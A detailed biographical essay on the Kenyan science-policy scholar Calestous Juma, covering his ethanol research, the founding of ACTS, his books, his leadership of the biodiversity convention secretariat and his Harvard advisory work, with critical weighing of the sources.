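# Calestous Juma: a life in science and technology policy, from Kenya to Harvard

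## Teacher, journalist and student of technology, 1953–1987

Calestous Juma (1953–2017) was a Kenyan scholar of science policy, the study and practice of how governments fund, direct and regulate science and technology. He founded the African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS) in Nairobi in 1988, headed the secretariat of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity from 1995 to 1998, and then worked at Harvard until his death. He is known for his research into how technologies and institutions change together, and for his long effort to persuade African governments to use science for development.

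Juma was born on 9 June 1953 in Busia, in western Kenya, and grew up in nearby Port Victoria, a fishing village on Lake Victoria. According to The Boston Globe's *Calestous Juma, 64, Champion of Sustainable International Development*, floods caused food shortages there, and his father pioneered the planting of cassava, a starchy root, to make up the shortfall. His mother, a farmer, switched to selling fish and other foods. As a boy, Juma repaired radios and record players.

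Norman Clark's *Royal Society Biographical Memoir* (2021) gives the fullest account of Juma's life. Clark presents him as someone who never followed the normal academic path and who looked for knowledge in practical work as much as in formal study. Clark was Juma's co-author, so his estimate of Juma's importance needs support from other sources. The obituaries give the same sequence of posts, so the outline of the early career does not depend on Clark.

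Juma qualified at Egoji Teachers' Training College in 1974 and taught science in Mombasa until 1978. According to his obituary in The New York Times, he wrote so many letters to the editor of the Daily Nation, a Nairobi newspaper, that it hired him as its first full-time science and environment correspondent. The encyclopedia entry *Juma, Calestous* calls him East Africa's first science and environmental journalist, a broader and less certain claim.

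He stayed at the paper for about a year. In 1979 he became a researcher at the Environment Liaison Centre, a Nairobi non-profit. Wangari Maathai, the environmentalist who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, brought him into non-profit work. There he edited Ecoforum, a journal published in three languages with readers around the world. It covered food production, energy use and genetic resources, meaning plant, animal or microbial material whose genes have actual or potential value, such as crop seeds. He later wrote his doctorate on energy and his first widely noticed book on seeds. In 1982 he left for the University of Sussex in England. The encyclopedia entry lists no bachelor's degree between his teaching certificate and his master's.

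### Sussex and evolutionary economics

Juma took his master's at the Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU) at Sussex in 1982–83 and stayed for a doctorate. The economist Christopher Freeman and the historian Asa Briggs had set up the unit in the 1960s. It brought economists together with scientists and engineers to study where innovations come from, why they succeed or fail in use, and how governments can influence both. Clark dates Juma's turn to evolutionary ideas to his time at Sussex.

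To see what was new in it, one has to start from the theory of growth that most economics departments taught. In Robert Solow's model of 1956, a country's output depends on its capital K, its labour L and the state of its technology A:

Y = A · F(K, L)

Each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before. A country that saves more therefore grows faster for a while, then settles onto a steady path where income per worker rises only as fast as A. The model takes A as given, with no firms that develop technology and no ministries that choose it. This is a large omission by Solow's own reckoning, because in 1957 he attributed to A about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949.

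Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist whose work Freeman revived, had started from the part that Solow left out. He argued that entrepreneurs introduce new products and methods, the successful ones drive out older firms, and the economy never returns to its previous balance. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter turned this into a formal theory in 1982, the year Juma arrived at Sussex. In their theory, firms follow routines, and those with disappointing profits search for better ones. Firms with profitable routines grow while the others shrink. This is the core of evolutionary economics, the view that economies change through the variation, selection and retention of technologies and institutions, and do not settle into an equilibrium.

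The difference matters a good deal for poor countries. If technology is a set of blueprints open to anyone, a government that gets prices right and finds the capital can buy what richer countries use. On the evolutionary view, much of a technology consists of skills and habits that people acquire by working with it, so a country can own a modern factory and still be unable to run, repair or improve it. Laws, banks and ministries also affect which technologies survive, so a machine that does well in one country may fail in another.

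### Fuel from sugar cane in Kenya and Zimbabwe

Juma's doctoral thesis applied this view to a single technology. Onyango (1991), in *Strategic National Information Management and Technology Transfer*, a Strathclyde thesis that drew heavily on Juma's, cites it as *Evolutionary Technical Change: The Case of Ethanol in Developing Countries* and dates it 1986. The encyclopedia entry also gives 1986, but calls the central concept "evolutionary technological change". Times Higher Education's *Calestous Juma, 1953-2017* (2018) dates his doctoral studies from 1983 to 1987. He may have finished the thesis in 1986 and received the degree in 1987, though this is a guess. During part of his doctoral studies, Juma was also in Nairobi, leading a project at the Public Law Institute.

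The concept was meant to explain how societies with different traditions and economies adapt to new technologies, and fuel alcohol was a good test of it. After the oil shock of 1973, several African countries with sugar industries considered making motor fuel from cane. Sugar mills leave molasses, a syrup that still contains sugar. Yeast ferments the sugar to ethanol, a still separates the ethanol from the water, and the fuel company blends the dried alcohol into petrol. Kenya relied on imported petroleum for more than 85 per cent of its commercial energy, and it had molasses to spare. Juma (1985) estimated in *Market Restructuring and Technology Acquisition* that Kenyan mills produced about 60,000 tonnes a year between 1973 and 1976 and that some 70 per cent of it was exported, at unsteady prices.

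That article compared Kenya with Zimbabwe, as did *Technology issues in the energy sector of developing countries* (Stuckey and Juma, 1985), a study of power alcohol written for the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). The two countries began three plants between them.

| | Kisumu, Kenya | Muhoroni, Kenya | Triangle, Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | State 51%, foreign-registered investors 49% | State 56%, foreign-registered investors 44% | Private sugar company |
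| Raw material | Molasses only | Molasses only | Molasses, cane juice or raw sugar |
| Planned alcohol output | 20 million litres a year | 18 million litres a year | About 40 million litres a year |
| Capital cost | US$125 million by August 1982 | US$27 million by August 1982 | US$6.4 million at 1980 prices |
| Outcome | Work stopped in 1982; no alcohol | On sale from 1983; below 30% of capacity until 1985, then about 75% | In production from 1980; about 40 million litres a year from 1983 |

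The costs are not strictly comparable, because both Kenyan plants included units for other products. The promoters of the Kisumu plant, the Madhvani Group, had planned from the start to make citric acid, yeast and vinegar as well. In 1978 they raised most of those quantities and added sulphuric acid and oxygen. Still, the alcohol unit there accounted for US$23 million of the total, more than three times what Triangle spent on a plant with twice the planned output.

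Juma's explanation focused on who chose the technology and what they knew when they chose it. In Kenya, the sugar companies brought the government complete proposals, and the government had no plan or data of its own to compare them with. In July 1977, a joint centre of the European Community and its African, Caribbean and Pacific partners told the Ministry of Industry that a plant of Kisumu's capacity should cost between US$18 million and US$24 million. The Madhvani proposal put the cost at about US$60 million, and ministers signed that same month.

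Loan terms narrowed the choice of technology further, because the Swiss and Austrian equipment suppliers arranged loans from banks in their own countries on condition that Kenya bought from them. The Kisumu company signed its Swiss equipment loan in November 1977, but the papers did not reach Parliament until June 1978, by which time the company had missed the deadline for the tendered price. By Juma's figures, as Onyango reports them, the new negotiations added US$2.4 million to the cost, as much as the payment to the Brazilian manufacturer for the equipment.

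Both Kenyan plants could use only molasses, although minor adjustments would have let them also take cane juice. Kenya at the time had more cane than its mills could crush, and some rotted in the fields. Another obstacle was the oil companies, which objected to changing their pumps and depots and wanted the alcohol producer to carry the legal risks. Years of talks produced no agreement, and in March 1983 the government ordered the companies to take the fuel. The Muhoroni plant had been ready since June 1982, but its owners could not sell alcohol in the meantime, and they missed the first repayment on their Austrian loan.

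Zimbabwe's programme began under the white minority government of Rhodesia, which had been under international sanctions since it declared independence from Britain in 1965. Juma found that business and government communicated well there, all the more so because of the sanctions. The project's managers surveyed suppliers abroad, studied what would happen if sanctions interrupted the work, and chose batch fermentation, an old technology that local firms could build. In this process, workers empty and sterilise the tanks after every run. Consultants from abroad drew up the design, but Zimbabwean workshops made about 60 per cent of the plant, and the company imported only specialised items such as heat exchangers and instruments.

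The plant also suited the estate around it. Wenmam and Tannock (1984), in *Ethanol as a Fuel Additive in Zimbabwe*, described how Triangle chose the plant's size. The sugar mill would boil its cane syrup twice, leaving molasses still fairly rich in sugar, and the company would buy poorer molasses from the neighbouring mill. The two supplies could keep the still at capacity without large amounts of fresh cane juice. The managers could use more of the cane for alcohol when the price of sugar fell, and more for sugar when it rose.

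In evolutionary terms, the two countries selected differently from much the same variety of technologies. In Zimbabwe, the people who would have to run the plant selected its technology and retained what they learned, while Kenya left the selection largely to lenders and contractors. Years after the Muhoroni plant opened, its Austrian supplier still held the drawings, and the operating company saw no need to master them.

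Zimbabwe differed from Kenya in more than its institutions. Sanctions gave its managers a strong reason to build locally, and Triangle was a single private company with its own cane and capital. Ownership alone might therefore account for much of the result. Malawi faced no sanctions, yet it started a fuel-alcohol plant in 1982 after first securing its molasses. This weakens the idea that only a country under sanctions could manage such a project. But Malawi's plant was also private, so its example doesn't separate the effect of careful choice from that of private ownership. In its first three years, Triangle's alcohol cost between 11 and 27 per cent more than imported petrol for the same energy, which Zimbabwe accepted in order to save foreign currency and secure its supply.

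Vogelbusch, the Austrian firm that had supplied the Muhoroni plant, disputed the published study in a five-page answer, which UNCTAD circulated as *Reply by Vogelbusch Co.* (1986) at the request of the Austrian delegation. The firm had a commercial reputation to defend, and Austria also had a stake, since an Austrian state-controlled company owned a tenth of the Kenyan venture. Even so, the reply suggests that Juma's work had reached the governments and companies it dealt with before he had finished at Sussex.

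### *Long-Run Economics*

In 1987 Juma and Clark published *Long-Run Economics: An Evolutionary Approach to Economic Growth*, which widened the argument from one fuel to growth in general. Equilibrium analysis works reasonably well while technology and institutions stay roughly the same, but both change over decades, and Clark and Juma held that a theory of growth has to start from how they change. Such change is hard to reverse. Kenya's oil refinery, for example, was built in the 1960s and enlarged in 1969, and it tied the country's fuel supply to the international oil companies. When alcohol fuel arrived a decade later, it had to fit into a system designed around petrol.

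The book also drew on the ethanol research, and Onyango took from it a description of the market in which Kenya had been buying equipment without quite realising it. Brazilian manufacturers dominated the trade in fuel-alcohol equipment after Brazil launched its national programme in 1975. Many of them did not look for customers abroad, so a government that waited for offers was unlikely to hear from them directly. One of these firms, Conger, made the equipment that a Swiss company sold to the Kisumu project, and it also owned five per cent of Vogelbusch, the supplier at Muhoroni. Onyango observed that Kenya might have bargained over the two orders together if anyone in the government had noticed the connection.

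The policy lesson is that a poor country should learn to search, compare and bargain before buying technology, and should make sure that each project leaves people able to do the next one better. This goes against both the advice to rely on correct prices alone and the habit of ordering a complete factory from abroad and counting the purchase as a transfer of technology.

Economists had long objected to theories of this kind. Edith Penrose had argued in 1952 that biological analogies mislead in economics because people act on purpose. Firms change their methods to solve problems, which is not why genes vary, so an economist who speaks of selection may overlook the decisions that most need explaining. Nelson and Winter had partly answered this objection by letting their firms search deliberately. The objection remains awkward for a book that offers advice, since advice assumes that somebody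 is free to choose.

The Kenyan government's own procedures required an expert report on the Kisumu project's viability, a count of the available molasses and a study of what would follow if the venture collapsed. Officials went ahead without them, and the committee that approved the project did not consider the contract changes that the Attorney General had recommended. Officials did learn something from visits to Brazil in 1980 and Zimbabwe in 1981. The second group recommended a plant that could use more than one raw material, but by then construction was three-quarters complete. As a partial explanation, Juma's thesis argued that Kenya's leaders expected conditions to return to normal and that the institutions they ran could manage only minor reforms. If he was right, the advice to strengthen those institutions faces the same obstacle, because the people who would have to act on it saw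 no need to change.

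## The Nairobi institute and the biodiversity convention, 1988–1998

Juma moved back to Kenya in 1987 and founded ACTS in Nairobi the next year. In his ethanol research, he had described a government that judged companies' proposals without data or plans of its own, and an institute outside the ministries could supply some of what they lacked. The centre was to study policy, train people and publish its findings on technology and sustainable development, with particular attention to farming. Juma later used ACTS as an example of how research institutes and policy makers work together, in a Harvard seminar described in the Belfer Center's *Knowledge and Agricultural Development in Africa*.

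Nairobi's Mennonite community, members of a Protestant church known for plain living, paid part of the institute's costs. "The Mennonites were my first real sponsors," Juma told the journalist Ehsan Masood, who recalled the interview in a 2017 tribute for Knight Science Journalism. When Masood asked whether Mennonites were against technology, Juma replied that they opposed consumption but valued innovation.

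No ministry ran ACTS, but *Transforming environmental governance*, an article on scholars who combine research with activism, found that Juma had to keep on good terms with foreign donors and avoid openly challenging the government of President Daniel arap Moi. Wangari Maathai, who did challenge it, was jailed several times.

Obituaries and biographies often call ACTS the first institution of its kind, but they define the kind differently. The encyclopedia entry *Juma, Calestous* calls it Africa's first independent think tank, while WGBH's *Scholar Calestous Juma leaves behind a legacy of leapfrog technology* (2018) calls it the first all-African think tank on sustainable development. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Calestous Juma, Ph.D* makes a narrower claim, that it was Africa's first independent policy research institution for environmental and technology issues.

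The broadest claim is wrong, because CODESRIA, a pan-African council for social science research, had been working in Dakar since 1973. According to ACTS itself, CODESRIA awarded the centre a prize in 1991. The narrow claim may well be right, but the CBD Secretariat's *Calestous Juma* words it almost exactly as Pew does, so the two probably drew on a single biography and should not count as separate evidence.

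The centre's books covered climate change in Africa, biotechnology, patents and land. Juma won a Pew fellowship in 1991, during which he developed a master's programme in technology and environmental policy at a Kenyan university and ran courses for young environmental leaders from Japan and seven countries in the region.

### A patent law for Kenya

Patents were one of the centre's first subjects. *Innovation and sovereignty* (Juma and Ojwang, 1989) collected nine chapters on how Kenya might protect inventions. Jackton Ojwang was a Kenyan legal scholar who later sat on the country's Supreme Court. Juma wrote one chapter on biological innovations and another on those of the *jua kali* (Swahili for "hot sun"), artisans who make and repair tools, stoves and vehicle parts in the open air. They constantly improve things but rarely invent anything that a patent office would recognise as new. The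 last two chapters proposed a new system of protection and a national patent law.

Kenya granted no patents of its own at that time. Under a law kept from the colonial period, the holder of a British patent could register it in Kenya, so a Kenyan inventor had to apply in Britain first. The Industrial Property Act of 1989 ended this dependence by creating the Kenya Industrial Property Office, which opened in 1990 and could grant patents to inventions that were new, involved an inventive step and had an industrial use. The act also offered a lesser form of protection, for utility models, to improvements too modest for a patent, which came close to what the *jua kali* needed. Foreign applicants had to act through a Kenyan agent, and in some cases the state could license others to use an invention without the owner's consent, in return for equitable payment.

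Sources differ on how much Juma contributed to the patent law. Four of his Harvard colleagues, including William Clark and John Holdren, call him a principal drafter in *Remembering Our Colleague Professor Calestous Juma*. ACTS claims only that its work influenced patent legislation. According to a legal article, *The Kenya Patent Law* (1994), the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright, advised on the Act, which as a result adopted the phrasing of a 1965 model law for developing countries. Much of the wording therefore predates Juma's interest in the subject. The book and the Act also appeared in the same year, so ACTS more likely joined a reform already under way than started one with its study.

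After the Act, it was still unclear whether patents would help Kenyans. Edith Penrose, whose objection to biological analogies in economics Juma and Clark had to face, had also argued that countries with few inventors gain little from granting patents to foreigners. *The Kenya Patent Law* made a related case for reform, recommending that Kenya name the sectors in which it would grant no patents and extend protection to products and processes that simplify foreign technology or adapt it to local conditions. The new office was also short of examiners, and Kenya joined an international patent treaty partly to use the staff and facilities of examining authorities abroad.

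Juma and Ojwang extended the argument about property from inventions to land in *In Land We Trust* (1996), a book of essays that grew out of the Pew fellowship. In it, Juma introduced the term "ecological jurisprudence" for the relationship between property rights and conservation. The relationship mattered in Kenya, where the colonial government had taken the forests and excluded the people who lived around them, and the state kept control after independence. People who cannot own or lawfully use a forest have little reason to look after it. Kenya did not recognise community ownership of land until 2016. *Transforming environmental governance* gives most of the scholarly credit for land reform to another Kenyan, the lawyer H.W.O. Okoth-Ogendo.

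### *The Gene Hunters*

The book that made Juma's name began with people he met after returning home. In the New York Times obituary, *Calestous Juma, 64, Dies; Sought Innovation in African Agriculture*, Hassan (2018) quotes him as saying that they had saved the seeds of fruits that had disappeared. The land had dried out, and they wanted to know whether scientists could grow the fruits with less water.

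Juma began *The Gene Hunters* (1989) by tracing how imported plants had strengthened the British Empire and then brought the United States to the front of world agriculture. Rubber is the best-known case. In 1876 Henry Wickham, an English planter, shipped some 70,000 rubber seeds from Brazil to Kew Gardens in London, and Kew sent seedlings to British colonies in Asia. By the First World War, Asian plantations produced more rubber than Brazil's forests. Brazil lost most of its market and received nothing for the seeds.

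Juma expected biotechnology to make such losses easier to inflict. A poor country often has one unusual crop to export. If laboratories elsewhere can alter that crop to grow in other climates, the country's customers no longer need to buy from it.

Juma also objected to patents on crops. Farmers had improved crops for thousands of years by choosing which seeds to keep, and collectors took samples of the results without paying for them. Breeders then crossed those samples into new varieties, which the law in richer countries increasingly allowed them to own. In 1980 the United States Supreme Court upheld a patent on a living bacterium. A firm could now add a gene to a plant and collect royalties on the whole plant. Juma argued that such royalties paid breeders and geneticists for farmers' work. He called the farmers' improvements the "heritage of humanity" and held that patents on crops had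 reduced genetic diversity and moved food production from small farmers to large companies.

The ethical point is stronger than the historical one. Farmers in much of Asia gave up old varieties for higher-yielding ones in the 1960s and 1970s, in countries that did not allow patents on plants, so patents cannot be the main cause of the loss of diversity. It is also not obvious who should pay whom. If every country had to pay for the crops it took from others, Kenya would have to pay too, because its maize came from the Americas, as did the cassava that Juma's father introduced to Port Victoria.

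Juma thought Africa could benefit from biotechnology. *The gene hunters* (1989), a notice of the book by the European-funded agricultural centre CTA, described its message as positive, saying that biotechnology suited Africa's scattered rural population and left room for ordinary people to take part. The last chapters, one of them a case study of Kenya, examined what a government would have to do to benefit. Juma set out policy options ranging from science policy and the conservation of genetic resources to new institutions, applying the evolutionary economics of his Sussex years to seeds. Readers who later saw his support for GM crops as a change of position may have remembered only the chapter on patents.

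### Did the book lead to the convention?

Several tributes link the book to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. According to Hassan, it "helped pave the way" for the treaty. Food Tank's *Remembering Calestous Juma* (2017) says it influenced the treaty's creation, and WGBH makes the strongest claim, that the book helped to create the treaty.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened its first expert group on a biodiversity treaty in November 1988, according to the review article *Harnessing Edible Wild Fruits*. Zed Books published *The Gene Hunters* three months later, in February 1989. The book therefore did not prompt the treaty work, but it could still have affected the contents of the treaty, which governments adopted in Nairobi in May 1992 and opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro that June. The negotiations certainly covered the book's subject, since developing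 countries insisted that a treaty on conservation must also deal with who profits from genetic resources. UNEP has its headquarters in Nairobi, so Juma was well placed to meet the people involved.

He also had official roles. Pew lists him as a member of the Rio conference secretariat's working party on biological diversity, and his Harvard colleagues call him a key adviser in the preparations for Rio. Dodds, in *Calestous Juma first permanent Executive Secretary of the Convention on Biological Diversity*, adds that he helped to prepare papers for the 1992 reunion of the Brundtland Commission, which had made "sustainable development" a common phrase. But the preparations for Rio and the treaty negotiations were separate processes, and none of the tributes connects the book to a particular article of the treaty. The convention also differs from the book on a central point, because it treats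 genetic resources as subject to the sovereign rights of states, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as a common heritage of humanity. Juma is most fairly described as one of several people who argued for sharing benefits while governments were negotiating.

Juma's clearest tie to the negotiators came after the treaty talks, when he edited *Biodiplomacy* (1994) with Vicente Sánchez, the Chilean diplomat who had chaired them. By "biodiplomacy" they meant a strategy for economic development that would meet the world's needs for food and medicine through innovation, biotechnology and trade in natural products, while preserving biodiversity and traditional knowledge. A Quartz obituary, which Nicholson (2020) reprinted in *Calestous Juma, RIP*, defined the term more loosely as the meeting point of technological innovation and international relations. Both definitions rest on the assumption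 that a country with many species but few laboratories has something to bargain with.

### Executive Secretary, 1995–1998

The convention has three goals: to conserve biological diversity, to use its components sustainably, and to share fairly the benefits from genetic resources. Under the third goal, a country that supplies a plant used to develop a new drug or seed should receive a share of the money, the research or the technology. The member states, known as parties, meet every year or two to make decisions. By May 1998 there were 171 parties.

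The Executive Secretary heads the staff who serve these meetings. He or she can draft the agenda, propose a budget, prepare the papers and speak for the convention in public, but cannot vote or compel a government to act. At Bratislava in 1998, delegates debated at length whether to instruct Juma to cooperate with the secretariat of the climate convention, and in the end they only requested it. Even his application to observe a World Trade Organization committee went before the parties.

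Angela Cropper, a development economist and lawyer from Trinidad and Tobago, had run the interim secretariat from 1993. Juma took over in 1995 as the first permanent Executive Secretary, when the secretariat still had no permanent home. At their meeting in Jakarta that November, the parties chose Montreal as its location, approved a larger budget, took up marine and coastal life as their first substantive subject and set up a working group on biosafety. Masood, then a new reporter at Nature, telephoned Juma's hotel late on a Sunday night after the meeting, and Juma probably spent more than an hour explaining the treaty to him.

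The parties met in Buenos Aires in November 1996 and agreed on a programme of work for agriculture and a more limited one for forests. They also settled terms with the Global Environment Facility, the fund that pays for the convention's projects in poorer countries, and called for a workshop on traditional knowledge. About 330 people from 62 governments and 148 indigenous, community and non-governmental groups attended the workshop in Madrid a year later. Traditional knowledge was the part of the convention closest to the subject of *The Gene Hunters*, and it got its own working group in 1998.

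The Bratislava meeting went less smoothly. It fell behind schedule from the first day, according to the *Summary report, 4–15 May 1998* (1998) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on UN environmental talks. The working groups did not meet until the third day, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the many side groups that then formed. Benin complained on behalf of the French-speaking countries about late and missing translations. The parties approved a budget of US$17.3 million for 1999 and 2000, but Japan and Mexico entered reservations, objecting to a lack of transparency and too little time to study it.

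Juma bears part of the responsibility for this, since he had presented both the plan of work and the figures, but the Bulletin also blamed a divided bureau (the committee of delegates that steers the meeting), uneven chairing and a round table of ministers that took up the opening days. The underlying dispute was about how much authority belonged to the convention and how much to UNEP, its parent body. UNEP's new head, Klaus Töpfer, spoke in Bratislava of the organisation's "sense of ownership", though he closed by supporting as much autonomy for the secretariat as possible.

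Juma told the same meeting that national reports showed the convention influencing social, political and economic behaviour. He ran its secretariat and so had an interest in that conclusion, and governments had only just begun to report, so it was early to judge. The record supports the more modest claim that in three years he moved an interim office to a permanent seat, served three meetings of the parties and left them with an agenda for the next three.

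### The biosafety protocol

In the mid-1990s governments were arguing over rules for moving living genetically modified organisms between countries. Europe and Africa wanted strict rules, while the United States thought strict rules would harm trade and science. According to Masood's tribute in Knight Science Journalism, Juma had the job of pushing the two sides to agree, and the Cartagena Protocol was the result.

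The idea was already in the treaty when he took the post. Article 19, as *Uganda's evolving national biosafety system* quotes it, required the parties to consider a protocol that would include "advance informed agreement", under which an exporter must tell the importing country about a modified organism and obtain its consent before shipping it. The working group that the parties created in Jakarta first met in Aarhus, Denmark, in July 1996. At that meeting, chaired by Veit Koester of Denmark, governments listed what a protocol might contain. At two meetings in Montreal in 1997, they worked through the disputed subjects and produced a single draft text, and in February 1998 they began to negotiate over the options in it. They had barely started on liability, meaning who pays if an organism does damage.

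The parties at Bratislava hoped to finish by early 1999, but the talks broke down that February in Cartagena, Colombia, in a dispute between the main grain-exporting countries and most of the others. Governments adopted the protocol in Montreal in January 2000, when Hamdallah Zedan of Egypt was running the secretariat. Juma can be credited with organising at least the first four rounds of talks, which produced the draft, but he had left before governments reached the compromise that made it a treaty.

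### Why he left

Only one of the tributes gives a reason for his departure in 1998. *In Memory of Calestous Juma* (Aerni, 2017) says Juma came to see that many donor countries, especially in Europe, had no interest in another part of Article 19, which promises developing countries priority access to the benefits of biotechnology. According to Aerni, those donors were using the convention and its biosafety protocol to prevent poor countries from adopting agricultural biotechnology.

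Aerni worked in Juma's programme at Harvard from 2000 to 2002 and could have heard this from him. But Aerni shares the view he attributes to Juma, was writing nineteen years later, and does not quote him. His account also leaves out the African governments. At Bratislava, Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda, Zimbabwe and others pressed for an early end to the biosafety talks. Rwanda, Burkina Faso and Tanzania wanted to keep the phrase "terminator technology" in a decision on genetic methods that make a crop's seeds sterile, so that farmers cannot replant them, but Australia, Canada and the United States had it removed. European donors may have encouraged African caution, but farmers' right to save seed was an African concern too, and Juma had done much to explain why.

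Juma may also have had other reasons to leave. His last full meeting had gone badly, and the quarrel over UNEP's authority must have made the post uncomfortable. Harvard Gazette's *Harvard Kennedy School Professor Calestous Juma, 64* (2017) quotes John Holdren, who recruited him after learning that he was "movable" from the convention. This suggests that Juma was ready to leave before Harvard made an offer, though Holdren did not say why. Even if he left disappointed, he remained interested in the treaty. Cyrie Sendashonga, whom Juma mentored at the start of her UN career, wrote in a comment under Masood's tribute that he had talked to her in 2017 about a book for the convention's twenty-fifth anniversary.

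## Harvard and advice to African governments, 1998–2017

Juma went to Harvard in 1998 as a special adviser at the Center for International Development, which the economist Jeffrey Sachs directed. According to the Harvard Gazette, Sachs helped John Holdren and William Clark recruit him. In 1999 Juma took charge of the Science, Technology and Innovation Project, which Sachs's centre ran jointly with the Belfer Center, a research centre on science and international affairs at the Harvard Kennedy School. He later directed the Belfer Center's Science, Technology and Globalization Project and a project on farming in Africa funded by the Gates Foundation.

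In 2002 he became professor of the practice of international development. Harvard gives this title to people who have distinguished themselves in a profession or in public life, and usually appoints them for renewable terms without tenure. By the time he arrived, Juma had published a dozen books and run an institute and a UN secretariat.

He taught courses on innovation, globalisation and sustainability, and an undergraduate seminar on biotechnology. He also chaired the faculty of the Mason Fellows programme, which brings mid-career officials and managers, mostly from developing countries, to Harvard for a master's degree. For people already in office, he ran short executive courses on innovation and economic development. He had studied the decisions of similar officials in his ethanol research. Clark and colleagues count another half-dozen books from the Harvard years, besides his work for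 advisory committees. Much of his advisory work was for the UN and the African Union.

### The UN report of 2005

In 2000 UN members agreed on the Millennium Development Goals, a set of targets for reducing poverty, hunger and disease by 2015. Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, commissioned the UN Millennium Project, led by Sachs, to work out how to meet them. Juma and Lee Yee-Cheong, a Malaysian engineer, coordinated its task force on science. Their mandate was a single target, the last one under the last goal, on sharing the benefits of new technologies. They interpreted it as covering every kind of technological innovation.

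In the UN Millennium Project's *Innovation* (2005), the task force argued that most developing countries had separate policies for industry, research and education, so they trained people and paid for research without connecting either to production. It also argued that countries should treat building roads, power stations and telephone networks as a chance to learn, because the work brings local engineers into contact with foreign firms and a wide range of technologies. South Korea, for example, had learned from a foreign consortium how to build a high-speed railway. Juma had drawn much the same lesson from Zimbabwe's ethanol plant twenty years earlier.

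The task force advised governments to concentrate on "platform" technologies, such as computing and biotechnology, that many industries can use. It said that universities should help to start companies and work on local problems, and that ministries should buy from new domestic firms to give them a first market. Each government should have a science adviser with a legal mandate, a budget and access to the president or prime minister. The task force thought that within five years governments could set up advisory bodies, review higher education and strengthen their programmes for new businesses.

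This advice contradicted much of what lenders had told poor countries. The task force defended selective support for particular industries and warned that cuts in public spending could damage the research institutes that breed new crops. Juma later argued, in an article described in *Rejected ideas ‘could have aided developing countries’* (2014), that the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had dismissed Schumpeter's ideas about innovation as irrelevant to poor countries. Ghana's economy had been level with South Korea's in 1957, he said, and then stagnated under the policies of these "pessimists". But Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, spent heavily on state factories in the 1960s, many of which ran far below capacity, so foreign pessimism is at most part of the explanation.

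It is hard to say what governments did with the report. The task force sent a draft to every head of state and government and thanked fourteen governments for their comments, but only two of these, Kenya and Zambia, were African. Some governments used drafts to assess their own needs. The preface described the report as a source of ideas rather than a collection of recommendations, so it contained little that a government could be held to. In *Innovation*, Juma and Lee (2013) credited their own report with a "key catalytic role" in raising awareness of science in development, though they thought developing countries still had much more to do. The UN's 2015 goals did give innovation a more prominent place, in a goal shared with industry and infrastructure, but many others had argued for that by then.

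### The biotechnology panel

On 30 June 2005, the African Union and its development programme, NEPAD, announced a panel on biotechnology. Kimani Chege reported that its co-chairs would be Juma and Ismail Serageldin, an Egyptian former vice-president of the World Bank. Its members disagreed about genetically modified (GM) crops. They included Tewolde Egziabher of Ethiopia, who had led African governments in demanding a strict biosafety protocol. The panel held public meetings and put its drafts online. Ogodo (2006) reported from its fourth meeting that it invited comments from the public.

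In the final report, Juma and Serageldin (2008), in *Freedom to Innovate*, treated biotechnology as a test of whether African countries could build up skills together. Few of them had enough scientists, laboratories and money to do it alone, and their earlier failure to develop skills in computing was now holding back their biology as well. The panel therefore proposed that each region specialise in a field where it already had some strength:

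| Region | Proposed speciality |
|---|---|
| Southern Africa | Health biotechnology |
| North Africa | Drugs made by biological methods |
| East Africa | Livestock |
| West Africa | Crops |
| Central Africa | Forests |

The panel proposed that universities, companies and research institutes within a region share staff and equipment. It suggested paying for the work through larger national research budgets, levies on industry and lotteries. It also wanted a council of presidents to ensure that governments acted on the Union's decisions about science.

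On safety, the panel recommended "co-evolution", in which a country develops its rules alongside the technology instead of trying to complete them first. It reasoned that a country without scientists who work on genes has nobody qualified to judge the risks. The panel also wanted regulators to consider what a country loses by refusing a technology. The weakness is that, in a small scientific community, the people best able to assess a new crop may be the ones developing it. The panel asked for transparent regulators with their own scientific expertise, which would help, but few countries could afford them.

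The heads of state acted on the least expensive part of the panel's advice. Abwao (2007) reported that at their January 2007 summit they endorsed a 20-year biotechnology plan but did not agree on a fund for science and innovation. According to CORDIS's *African Union adopts biotechnology plan*, the plan provided for cooperation based on regional strengths, as the panel had proposed. In 2008 the Union had still not formally endorsed the panel's full report. In 2013 COMESA, the common market for eastern and southern Africa, created a council of scientific advisers, which came close to the panel's advice on institutions.

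### *The New Harvest*

Juma wrote his book on African farming as an instruction manual for governments. First published in 2011, it argued that Africa could feed itself within a generation. Harvard Magazine's *Calestous Juma promotes African agriculture* gives the book's main figures. Farmers irrigated only 4 per cent of Africa's crop area, compared with 39 per cent in South Asia, and used less than a tenth of the world's average amount of fertiliser per hectare. About 70 per cent of Africans lived more than two hours' travel from a market. Food production per person had fallen over forty years because the total harvest grew more slowly than the population. The magazine reports this as a fall in food production, without specifying that it was per person.

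Juma saw room for improvement in these figures because governments know how to remedy the shortages they describe. The shortages are connected. A farmer far from a market pays more for fertiliser and gets less for the crop, so buying more fertiliser may not be worth it until someone builds a road. Juma therefore praised a Ugandan project that built secondary roads to link farms with markets. He thought such roads did more for the economy than impressive new highways.

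Juma made a similar case for regional markets. A processing plant or power station may be too large for one small country to use fully, but several countries can share it. His examples included the West African Power Pool, through which fourteen countries cooperated on electricity, and a COMESA scheme to make fish burgers for export to Europe. He also argued for technical education, because countries needed people to run the plants, maintain the roads and advise farmers, and most African students of agriculture graduated without practical experience.

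One critic complained that the book offered so many solutions that a government would not know where to begin. Juma replied, "It doesn't matter where you start, so long as you get started." This is reasonable as encouragement, but it is hard to reconcile with his own research. Kenya started on the Kisumu ethanol plant before comparing suppliers, and never produced any alcohol there. A government with little money has to choose, and the order matters when one investment is useless without another.

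Juma sent a signed copy of *The New Harvest* to every African president, and the leaders of Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda launched the book together in Arusha. In the second edition, Juma (2015) noted that the five leaders had not yet read it and took this as a sign that they were willing to take risks with new ideas. He reported that several presidents had since made farming a priority and that nine countries had joined Grow Africa, a US$10 billion partnership with business. Eleven countries had met the targets of the African Union's farming programme and seen their productivity rise.

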